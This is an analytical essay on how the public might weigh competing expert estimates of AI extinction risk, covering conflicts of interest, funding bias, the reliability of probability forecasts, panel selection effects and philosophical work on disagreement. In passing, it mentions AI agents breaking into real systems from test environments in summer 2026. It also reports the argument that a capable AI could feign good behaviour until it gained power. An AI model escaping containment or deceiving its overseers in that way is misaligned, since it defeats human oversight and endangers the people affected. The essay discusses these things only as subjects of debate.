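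The argument is most effective against the idea that insiders must know something. When people with access to secret models are frightened, the public may conclude that the models are frightening, but this doesn't follow if those people would have been frightened anyway. For example, Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes with alarm Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned. Senior staff may be more worried because they have seen more of the models. They may also own more shares, which would fit the marketing theory, or have joined when the company recruited mainly from its founders' friends. Separating these explanations would require comparing senior staff who came from the rationalist world with those who didn't, and checking whether each group's concern rose when stronger models arrived.

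Part of Alexander's evidence helps Newport. His proof that Amodei was worried in 2013 is a 62-page record of a debate between Amodei, Yudkowsky and other people interested in AI safety. The record shows that Amodei's fear predates Anthropic's profits, but also that he was already associating with people in that field. Alexander is one of the best-known rationalist writers, so a reader who accepts the community argument will want to discount his opinion too. But his case against profit as the explanation for Amodei's fear consists largely of dates and public statements, which anyone can check.

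### Concern outside the community

A better reply to Newport is that many concerned people have no connection with the rationalists. Most of the researchers in Grace's surveys had thought little about AI risk, and few of the AI experts in Field's survey knew the vocabulary of Yudkowsky's community. Rationalist ideas could still have reached these researchers through the press, but few of them can have become concerned by taking part in the community. Hinton and Bengio say the speed of progress changed their minds.

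The rationalists also did not invent the worry. A reader who replied to Newport's earlier essay on superintelligence named Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who all wrote about machines surpassing people decades before Yudkowsky did. Newport dates the idea of self-improving AI to the 1960s, though he takes its age as a sign that it is a worn-out fantasy.

The Samotsvety forecasters' estimates give a rough idea of how much involvement in effective altruism affects judgments of AI risk. The five who had not been highly engaged in the movement gave a lower risk than the group as a whole, but still far higher than most superforecasters did. Five is a small sample, and they may have picked up opinions from their six colleagues.

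As a test, Newport proposes looking at AI leaders who have few links to rationalism. He names China, where he says people treat AI as a lower-risk technology to share and sell, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. This is the right kind of comparison, but he chose his examples badly. In Grace's 2023 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median estimate of the risk than the rest. Singal is baffled that anyone would defer to the Chinese Communist Party on this question, and calls it silly to treat Huang as unbiased merely because he tells people not to panic.

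Singal also objects to what he calls the Weirdo Argument. Many rationalists have unusual social lives, and some practise polyamory, but that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Newport's reasoning about prior conviction is better than this, though he sometimes makes the cruder argument too, as when he writes that the companies' staff are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably".

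### The interests of unconcerned judges

Huang told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030. Nvidia, his company, was then worth $5.3 trillion, more than any other, because of demand for the chips that AI runs on. Asked why Americans should trust him, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of its products, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. That answer is reasonable for accidents that customers would notice but weak for extinction, because Nvidia earns money in every year before a catastrophe, while a pause in AI development would hurt its sales at once. Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, takes its headline from Huang's remark about people who warn of doomsday. Anyone who dismisses their warnings because of suspected motives has at least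 as much reason to dismiss Huang's reassurance.

LeCun has a similar but smaller stake. He runs AMI Labs, which Astral Codex Ten values at $3 billion. The company builds "world models", AI systems that deal with the physical world instead of language, and LeCun expects them to overtake the language models sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Heavy AI regulation could hurt a young company like his. He also has a commercial reason to call his rivals incompetent, and he blames their "leaky and horribly designed" test environments for the summer's hacking incidents.

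Alexander's defence of Amodei and Altman also applies to LeCun. He was unconcerned about AI risk before he founded AMI Labs, so the company did not create his opinion. The defence is slightly weaker in his case because he had spent the previous twelve years at Meta, which also develops AI, but nothing suggests that he is insincere.

The table lists the main ways each group could gain money, influence or reputation. It does not show whether these incentives have affected anyone's judgment.

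| Judges | Gain if people think the risk is high | Gain if people think the risk is low | Verdict their interests favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI | Publicity, and rules that hold back rivals | No pause, fewer rules, calmer customers | Unclear |
| Nvidia | Very little | Continued sales of chips | Low risk |
| LeCun and AMI Labs | Rules aimed at language models, if they spare other kinds of AI | Freedom for a young company to grow | Mostly low risk |
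| AI risk organisations | Grants and political influence | Very little | High risk |
| University AI researchers | Grants for work on safety | Company funding, and respect for their field | Unclear, probably low risk |
| Former employees who give warnings | Fame, and jobs with campaign groups | The value of any shares they kept | Mostly high risk, once they have left |
| Authors and commentators | Readers, if they are known for warning | Readers, if they are known for reassuring | Whatever they said before |
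| Superforecasters | Very little | Very little | Neither |

Excluding everyone with a clear interest would not settle the dispute. Hinton and Bengio have no AI company to promote, although both now campaign about the danger. On the other side, Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* names Melanie Mitchell among the researchers who doubt that existing neural networks are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is near. Unlike Huang, who sells AI chips, she works at the non-profit Santa Fe Institute.

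### Testimony against interest

People seldom say things that will lose them money or damage their reputation unless they believe them. Courts in many countries rely on this when they admit second-hand evidence of a statement that damaged the person who made it. For the same reason, a layperson can reasonably give extra weight to statements about AI that go against the speaker's interests.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and that two people know the truth. One runs a chip company and would warn of the danger 30% of the time if it were real and 3% of the time if it weren't. The other runs a safety charity and would warn 95% of the time if the danger were real and 76% of the time if it weren't. The chip executive is ten times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real than if it isn't, so his warning should raise the listener's estimate from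 5% to about 34%. The charity director is only 1.25 times as likely to, so a warning from the director should raise it to about 6%.

Reassurance, by contrast, should count for more from the charity director than from the chip executive. If the executive says that AI is safe, the listener's estimate should fall only from 5% to 3.7%. If the director says so, it should fall to 1.1%. The listener can reach these figures without accusing either speaker of lying, by asking how often each would say the same thing if the facts were different.

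By this reasoning, the resignations deserve some extra weight. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before he would have received his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips that would make AI faster and cheaper. The extra weight applies mainly at the time of the sacrifice. Kokotajlo went on to found a non-profit that warns about AI, so his later warnings no longer go against his interests.

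Two things limit what the resignations can prove. Unlike the people in the example, real employees don't know the truth. Giving up $2 million shows that a man believes in the danger, but he could have got that belief from his friends, so his resignation doesn't answer the community argument. The evidence may also be lopsided. A risk specialist who gave up her grants because she decided the danger was tiny would also be testifying against her interest, but news of her departure would probably not reach 100 million people overnight.

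### How far money bends findings

None of this shows how large the effect of an interest usually is. Medicine has the best data, because companies and public bodies often test the same kinds of treatment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would.

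The effect is real but smaller than in Goldman's cancer drug example, where the equivalent ratio was about 1.5. Sponsored studies are still evidence, and a doctor who ignored them all would lose a great deal of sound research. But taking them at face value would lead the doctor to overrate new drugs.

Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If conclusions matched results in 90% of the other studies, they would match in about 75% of the sponsored ones. Flaws detected by standard checks of study methods did not explain the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other possible sources of bias that the reviewers considered, such as the choice of question, selective reporting and a flattering summary. Some of the difference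 may also arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed.

Interests could distort opinions about AI by more than the 27% found for drug trials. Patients and measured outcomes limit how far a sponsor can push a trial's result, but no measurement limits a person's p(doom). However, no one has made a similar comparison for AI risk, so the medical figures show only that money tends to matter even among careful scientists who follow strict rules.

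*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), compares the way large technology companies fund universities with the methods that tobacco companies once used to influence research. Among computer science professors at four leading North American universities, they found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from these technology companies. They did not test whether the funded professors reached different conclusions from the rest.

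Their finding weakens a reassuring result from Grace's 2023 survey. Researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median risk, which seems to show that company salaries make little difference. But if many of the academics also take company money, the comparison is partly between two groups with the same financial interest. It is also hard to say whether that interest raises or lowers their risk estimates. For years the obvious way to please a technology company was to play down the dangers of its products, but now some of the companies' own leaders are calling for caution.

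### Who pays for the surveys and tournaments

Many of the studies in this debate depend on money or staff from people concerned about AI risk, including Grace's and Field's surveys, the adversarial collaboration between forecasters and the study of Soares's talk at Harvard. An unconcerned reader can reasonably notice this, as a patient might notice who paid for a drug trial.

Funders have not reliably got the answers they might have wanted. The adversarial collaboration barely changed the views of its unconcerned forecasters, and the organisers published that result. A finding against a funder's interest deserves extra weight for the same reason that a person's statement against their own interest does.

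Funders probably have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over the answers they get. Organisations that worry about extinction pay for surveys that ask about it directly, and these produce more alarming headlines than an open question like O'Donovan's. Neither kind of result is false, but funding influences which question researchers ask again. Grace's team publishes its raw data, which lets critics check the analysis but not find out how respondents would have answered other questions.

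### When a belief's origin matters

Newport explains where a belief came from. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but other chemists could test the idea, and it was right.

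The origin of a belief matters when the belief itself is the only evidence. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is worthless even when the temperature happens to be 20, because it would have shown the same at any other temperature. A person's opinion is likewise worthless as evidence if he would have held it whatever the facts were. The interest argument is that a judge would give the same verdict anyway because it benefits him, and the community argument is that he would give it anyway because his friends do.

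Newport can therefore fairly cite rationalist culture against someone who says "trust the insiders, they are terrified", but not against the insiders' reasoning, which would be just as good or bad if a stranger had written it. The writer C. S. Lewis insisted that people show an opponent is wrong before explaining how he came to be so silly, and he made fun of those who just assumed it. Newport does try to show that the insiders are wrong, arguing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that larger language models will not be enough, and that companies rely on self-improving AI to avoid the technical details. If he is right, the history of the rationalists explains why clever people made a mistake, but otherwise it is irrelevant.

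Discrediting a witness should also return a listener to what she believed before he spoke. Suppose she thought the risk was 2%, then raised her estimate to 10% after hearing several alarmed insiders. If she learns that they would have been alarmed whatever the actual risk, she should go back to 2%, but not to zero, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. Talking Points Memo makes the same distinction when it calls the movements' ideas absurd but warns that their absurdity doesn't show that AI is fine.

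A listener can test whether a belief's origin makes it worthless by asking whether the people who hold it have ever changed their minds in response to evidence or argument. The rationalists' record is mixed. Yudkowsky at first hoped that superintelligence would save the world and later concluded that it would probably destroy it, so his view of the danger was evidently open to revision. But he kept the assumption that AI would transform everything, which Newport says the community never questions.

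Background can shape the beliefs of unconcerned people too. Someone who has spent a career repairing machines may come to expect that every fault can be fixed. LeCun's view that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable" could come from that expectation, from his commercial interest or from a sound understanding of computer security. His biography can't show which. Investigators would have to find out what the agents were told to do, what they did instead, and whether a better test environment would have contained them.

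## The case for trusting no one's probabilities

Some writers think nobody's estimate of AI risk deserves trust, however honest or independent the person giving it, because nobody has a method that could produce a reliable one. They therefore consider it a mistake for a layperson who discounts like-minded judges and those with a stake in the answer to look for somebody else to believe.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed case for this view in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They reissued it there in October 2026 and wrote that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They object specifically to governments acting on the numbers. They don't mind if academics or companies forecast extinction for their own purposes, and they don't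 accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also exempt other forecasts about AI from their criticism. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, and thinks it is extremely valuable. He and Kapoor expect forecasters to do better on questions such as when AI will reach a certain test score or how it will affect jobs, because people can check the answers and see who tends to be right.

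### How a forecaster could convince a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to ask for the evidence behind AI forecasts, as most would if two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They think a forecaster could offer a sceptic only three kinds of evidence: the frequency of similar past events, a calculation from a reliable model, or a record of good judgment.

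Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from past frequencies in a reference class, a set of similar cases such as other drivers in the same city. A different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015, but that a forecaster could still treat it as another failed negotiation or another withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, the reference classes people have tried include the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or to lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*,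 there are too few to establish a trend, and a trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones people fear.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Physicists also used a model in 1942, when they wondered whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere alight. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it released it. AI risk depends on inventions and politics, for which there are no such equations. Some researchers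 predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and doesn't help predict whether people would lose control of AI.

Without data on how often similar events have happened or a model of what causes them, a forecaster can only appeal to her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor give that record no weight on AI risk, just as a good record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecast of an alien landing.

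Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how poorly scores detect forecasters who overestimate the risk of rare disasters. They compare a forecaster who gives the true probability of every event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect the second forecaster's error.

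That conclusion is too strong because it assumes that the two people forecast different events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough under either scoring rule, and only about 1,000 if every event has less than a 1% chance. An organiser with enough time could run such a test, but only on events such as unusual storms and unexpected resignations.

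### Reasons the public can examine

A government that acts on a forecast owes citizens an explanation, because they can't ignore a law as they could a racing tip. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that wanted to use them bear most of the burden, and they are entitled to ask why. If the government answers that the median expert said 5%, they learn only that some people are worried.

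In El Periódico's *La IA predictiva es una vía rápida hacia el totalitarismo* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to algorithms that predict how people will behave and refuse them public aid without giving reasons, because reasoning with citizens is part of democracy. An official who defends a law with a p(doom) he can't explain similarly fails to give citizens reasons.

Numbers can also mislead the officials who use them. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think a figure about a thousand times lower would suit that label. They complain that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Officials who take the numbers literally may do worse, because multiplying even a small probability by billions of deaths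 can seem to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development.

The demand for public reasons applies to governments. A student deciding whether to work on AI safety doesn't have to justify her beliefs to people who reject them, and may reasonably act on a hunch. Only the argument about missing methods matters for an individual deciding whom to believe.

### Forecasts as wishes

Véliz is suspicious of predictions in general. She sees them as guesses influenced by what people want, and often as bids for power. An executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything wants people to behave accordingly and buy his product, and one who spreads fear may want people to give him more power in return for safety. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) advises readers to ask who is making a prediction, who gains if others believe it, and what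 data it comes from.

These are useful questions, but calling predictions guesses doesn't discredit any particular prediction. In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, Véliz gives the example of a weather app. If it rains on 60% of the occasions when the app gives a 60% chance of rain, its forecast is still a guess, but a very good one. Nobody has tested a p(doom) in this way, which is again Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Wishes also don't explain all the warnings equally well. Most people who expect AI to kill them presumably don't want it to, although some may want the attention the warning brings.

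Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells the strategist Kees van der Heijden's story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer, who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They didn't think seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even with a perfect forecast they could have made the wrong machines. Someone who knew that the risk from AI was exactly 7% would likewise not know which failure to prevent. Harford wonders whether people exchange estimates to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

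### Deciding without a number

The most common reply is that governments have to do something, and whatever they do implies a rough judgment of the risk. Suppose allowing open models would bring a benefit worth 1 unit whatever happened, but would also cause a loss of 1,000 units if an AI catastrophe followed. Allowing them would then make sense only if the chance of that catastrophe were below one in a thousand. An official who allows them while refusing to discuss probabilities is acting as if the chance were that low.

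Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by arguing that nobody knows the other figures in such a calculation either, and that no figure can express what is lost when a state restricts freedom without adequate reasons. They want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, and funding research on risks. In an October 2026 follow-up for AI as Normal Technology, they add that governments spend far too little on defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. A 2019 international report put the cost of adequate preparation for pandemics at $1–2 per person per year in most countries.

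This works well except when a policy helps in one future and does harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models would spread power more widely if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend that governments cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course. That is sensible if the danger is small or will become clear well in advance, but reckless otherwise. Their recommendation therefore depends on a judgment about probability, even though they don't state a number.

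Others reply that a rough number is enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats even a 1% chance within a decade as a reason for precautionary measures. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that 2% and 17% call for much the same response. This argument works when all the plausible estimates are above the threshold for action. But Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody can establish whether the risk is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

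The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's non-profit, objects to treating such uncertainty as a reason to relax. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) recalls the economist Tyler Cowen's description, in early March 2020, of two attitudes to the new coronavirus. One group extrapolated the virus's rapid growth. The other reasoned as superforecasters often do and expected little to change, and that month it was badly wrong. The AI Futures Project concedes that other scares, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing. One pandemic can't show how often alarm is justified, but it does show that a danger can be serious even when there is no proof of it.

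### What disagreement reveals

Véliz argues that the enormous range of published estimates shows that everyone is clueless. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus when she replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks the estimates are informative even when they differ, especially if people track how they change. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) describes forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers published confident and contradictory articles. The Metaculus community's forecast rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

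Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that example, because wars have precedents and troop movements are evidence. They say that hardly any evidence could change a forecaster's mind about AI extinction, so the estimates mostly reflect what forecasters already believed. This claim was easier to defend in 2024 than after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real systems, although people still disagree about what those incidents mean.

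The skeptics' argument is harder to apply to nuclear war. The AI Futures Project reports that the middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and that two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Yet few people conclude that governments should ignore the danger. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary even more, by a factor of a hundred or more within the 2022 tournament. But both sides say that AI differs from other risks only in degree, and neither explains how much disagreement makes a forecast useless.

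A wide range of estimates isn't evidence that the risk is small, either. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 10%, a listener who thinks they are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject her premise, because they don't think either forecaster knows anything she doesn't. Some of the low estimates may also depend on the policy under discussion, as another of Hanania's commenters points out. A forecaster may expect no disaster because she expects governments to restrict AI, and it would then be a mistake to cite her estimate as an argument against restrictions.

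### Judging the arguments instead

People who distrust the numbers usually recommend examining the arguments. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, want people to look closely at how a catastrophe would happen. A RAND study ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but concluded that an AI might cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The two writers ask why an AI that could take over that much industry in secret couldn't also make more warheads, an objection that any attentive reader can follow.

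Other steps are much harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI with dangerous goals would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Concerned judges answer that a clever enough AI would behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to help detect lies. A layperson can understand these arguments without knowing whether the detection methods are good enough. To find out, she has to ask an expert, so she again faces Goldman's problem of choosing between experts who disagree.

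Narayanan and Kapoor would require whoever wants a restriction to explain it, but they don't say how a novice should assess the arguments. Some of their proposals, such as monitoring AI failures and paying researchers with opposing views to work together, might make that easier over time.

### Whether the rule also covers reassurance

If nobody can establish that the risk is 10%, the same is true of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They suspect that even the superforecasters' estimates are far too high, but add that "we just can't know for sure". Hickman says they call the risk negligible, which isn't quite fair, since they only recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

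The same essay ends, however, by claiming that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. The two positions are compatible, because a change can increase a risk whose size is unknown, as removing a smoke alarm makes death by fire more likely. But restrictions on AI could both raise and lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could do damage everywhere, but they also admit that restrictions might help to contain a superintelligence. To say which effect is larger, they need the kind of judgment they tell governments not to rely on. In their 2026 follow-up, they even suggest that the warnings are "sincere but simply wrong",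 although believing only that nobody knows the risk would justify calling them unsupported, not wrong.

They do openly defend one asymmetry, listing reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. They argue that people use high estimates to justify restrictions, and whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case. A prosecutor bears a similar burden, and failing to meet it can justify an acquittal without showing that the defendant is innocent. In the same way, a government may decline to restrict AI for lack of proof, but that doesn't show AI is safe.

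The burden of proof is also debatable. Liberal states restrict people's freedom to endanger others, and neighbours of a planned chemical plant can reasonably ask its owner to show that it is safe. Véliz herself told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. On that view, the companies building advanced AI also owe the public reasons.

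Véliz is not fully consistent either. She writes that the superforecasters, whose estimates are low, are probably closer to the truth than more worried forecasters, but she can't know that if everyone is clueless. Less careful critics make much stronger claims. Huang's 0% is a forecast, and so is the headline of Ball's article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Neither man has a reference class, a tested model or a record of predicting unprecedented disasters.

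## Whether being worried can disqualify a judge

Even people who distrust every estimate of AI risk have to rely on somebody's judgment, and many would rather hear from someone calm. Some critics of the warnings go further and treat concern as a sign of bias, or calm as a sign of neutrality. Singal complained that Newport did this when he used Jensen Huang as an example.

A rule that excludes AI experts for being concerned is circular, because only unconcerned experts can pass it. Preferring a calm judge sounds like ordinary caution, since frightened people sometimes exaggerate. But a patient who shows a scan to ten doctors and ignores every doctor who looks worried will come away reassured whatever the scan shows, unless all ten look worried.

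### A panel with one possible verdict

Suppose that 40 of every 100 AI experts would be concerned if AI were dangerous, and 10 would be concerned if it were safe. These experts are often wrong, but their opinions still carry some information. A listener who starts with a 10% probability of danger and hears one randomly chosen expert say they aren't concerned should lower that probability to about 7%, because experts say this 90% of the time if AI is safe and 60% if it isn't.

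Now an organiser removes every concerned expert before forming a panel. If AI is dangerous, 60 experts remain, and they all say "safe". If AI is safe, 90 remain, and they all say "safe". The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is on each assumption, is therefore

P(panel says "safe", if AI is safe) / P(panel says "safe", if AI is dangerous) = 1 / 1 = 1.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind, so the listener's estimate stays at 10%. Adding more unconcerned experts to the panel would not help. The members may still have good arguments, which she can examine, but she learns nothing from their agreement. She would learn more from the number of experts the organiser turned away, because 40 exclusions suggest danger and 10 suggest safety, but she would then be relying on the people he excluded.

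A defender of the rule who argues that fear makes concerned experts' opinions worthless cannot consistently treat other experts' lack of concern as showing that AI is safe. Suppose 40 of every 100 experts would be concerned whether or not AI was dangerous. The other 60 would then be unconcerned either way, so their opinions would be worthless too.

The defender could instead identify anxious people by some other means, such as a personality test, and exclude them. That rule would not be circular, but it would also exclude anxious people who think AI is safe and allow calm people who put the risk at 30%.

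### Filters that let some people through

Real selection rarely removes everyone on one side. Suppose a field has 40 concerned and 60 unconcerned judges, and an organiser keeps all the unconcerned ones but keeps each concerned one with a probability of only 0.25. On average the panel will have 10 concerned and 60 unconcerned members, so 14% of it will be concerned, compared with 40% of the field. Someone who knows the two rates can correct for this by dividing each group by its rate:

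10 / 0.25 = 40 concerned, and 60 / 1 = 60 unconcerned.

In practice the rates are usually unknown, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the organiser had kept half of the concerned judges, the same panel would imply that 25% of the field was concerned. If he had kept a tenth, it would imply 62.5%. Chance also matters. The panel could easily have included 7 or 13 concerned judges instead of 10, which would change the corrected count from 40 to 28 or 52. If the organiser keeps none of them, no correction is possible, because nobody on the panel represents the people he left out.

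A partial filter also changes how much each opinion should move a listener's estimate of the danger. If 40 of every 100 experts would be concerned if AI were dangerous and 10 if it were safe, reassurance from a random member of the filtered panel should lower the estimate from 10% to only 8.9%. A warning from a random member should raise it to 37%, compared with 31% for a warning from an expert chosen without a filter. The panel's warning is stronger evidence because a panel selected against concern would have hardly any concerned members if AI were safe.

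### The same rule in reverse

Concerned people can make the same mistake. In an online discussion of existential risk estimates, one participant mostly paid attention to people who had shown that they could "reason seriously about weird futures". The participant could think of nobody who met this standard and also put the risk below about 10%, except possibly the economist Robin Hanson.

Someone who thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to spend years demonstrating the skill that the requirement seems to test. Another participant replied by comparing this to tax policy. He had never shown that he could reason seriously about tax, because he thought the long-term future mattered more. A tax policy enthusiast could dismiss his view of what matters on the grounds that he hadn't studied tax. He also named people who he thought had considered the future carefully and still gave low estimates,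 including Ben Garfinkel, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 0–1%.

A panel limited to people who "take the risk seriously" may therefore say "dangerous" whether or not AI is dangerous, in which case its verdict would again have a likelihood ratio of 1. This standard is circular if taking the risk seriously means giving it a high probability. If it means having studied the arguments, unconcerned people can also qualify, as the unconcerned forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did without changing their minds.

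### Setting aside one's own answer

Philosophers have studied the closely related question of how to assess someone who disagrees with you. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often before, but this time one calculates that each person owes $43 and the other calculates $45. The first friend can't reasonably treat the answer of $43 as proof that the other made the mistake. That would violate Christensen's independence principle, which is that you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own answer to a question when deciding how much weight to give another person's opinion on it.

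In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) illustrates the mistake of ignoring the principle with two friends who seem equally good at judging horse races. They watch a long series of races and never learn the results. If one of them assumes in each disagreement that she is 70% likely to be right, she will end up almost certain that she is the better judge, without having seen a single result. Someone who counts every warning about AI as an error, and then cites those errors as a reason to distrust concerned experts, is making the same mistake.

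The principle still allows a good deal of distrust. *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen 2014) describes a man at a music contest who insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and who turns out to be Aksel's father. A listener can discount his opinion because parents tend to overrate their children, which is true whoever played better. Someone could discount a worried judge in the same way by showing that she had overestimated several earlier dangers that both sides now agree were small.

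A listener may also use facts about how a judge reasoned. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives the example of a friend who is bad at sums with sevens, on a night when the bill has three sevens. Likewise, a critic could argue that the case for concern depends on extending rapid trends, and that a certain judge has extended such trends too far in other subjects. But the critic can't use her forecast about AI as proof that she extends trends too far. In another of Christensen's examples, a pilot flies so high that thin air may be affecting his thinking. He can't rule this out by observing that he has calculated his fuel correctly, because he has reason to doubt that calculation.

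Reasons for distrusting opponents can seem independent of the dispute and still be too convenient. In the 2014 paper, Christensen imagines liberals who suspect economists of favouring the rich because economists tend to be well off, and conservatives who suspect them of favouring the left because universities prefer to hire liberals. Neither suspicion assumes an answer about the minimum wage. But discrediting opponents indirectly supports what we already believe, so Christensen expects people to overrate such reasons and advises them to be more generous to opponents than they feel inclined. In the AI dispute, people similarly suspect one side of being swayed by rationalist friends and the other by company profits.

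A large group's opinion is also harder to explain away than one person's. A friend who gives an absurd total for the bill may be drunk or joking, but Christensen points out that this can't explain why ten professors disagree with ten others. Anyone who attributes the high estimates in Grace's 2024 survey to panic has to believe that about half of the researchers were panicking.

### Opponents who disagree about everything connected

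Elga thinks that some disagreements leave no neutral way to rate an opponent. In his example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these issues. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. She could try to set aside her views on all the connected issues, but those include her views on what makes someone a good judge of ethics. Elga concludes that without them she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability, so she doesn't have to give Beth's view the same weight as her own.

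AI experts can be in a similar position. A concerned researcher and an unconcerned one may disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will have goals, whether people could switch it off, and whether thought experiments can answer any of these questions. On Elga's view, each may reasonably expect the other to be wrong about extinction.

Elga says this does not excuse people from listening to opposing arguments, and that when a disagreement is less deep, they should change their views more than most people do. Christensen also doubts that the neutral ground ever disappears completely, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to compromise weakens gradually as a disagreement widens. The two sides of the AI dispute still have a good deal of common ground. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration expected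 AI to surpass people at most mental work by 2100, and both sides accept forecasting scores and scientific publications as evidence of ability.

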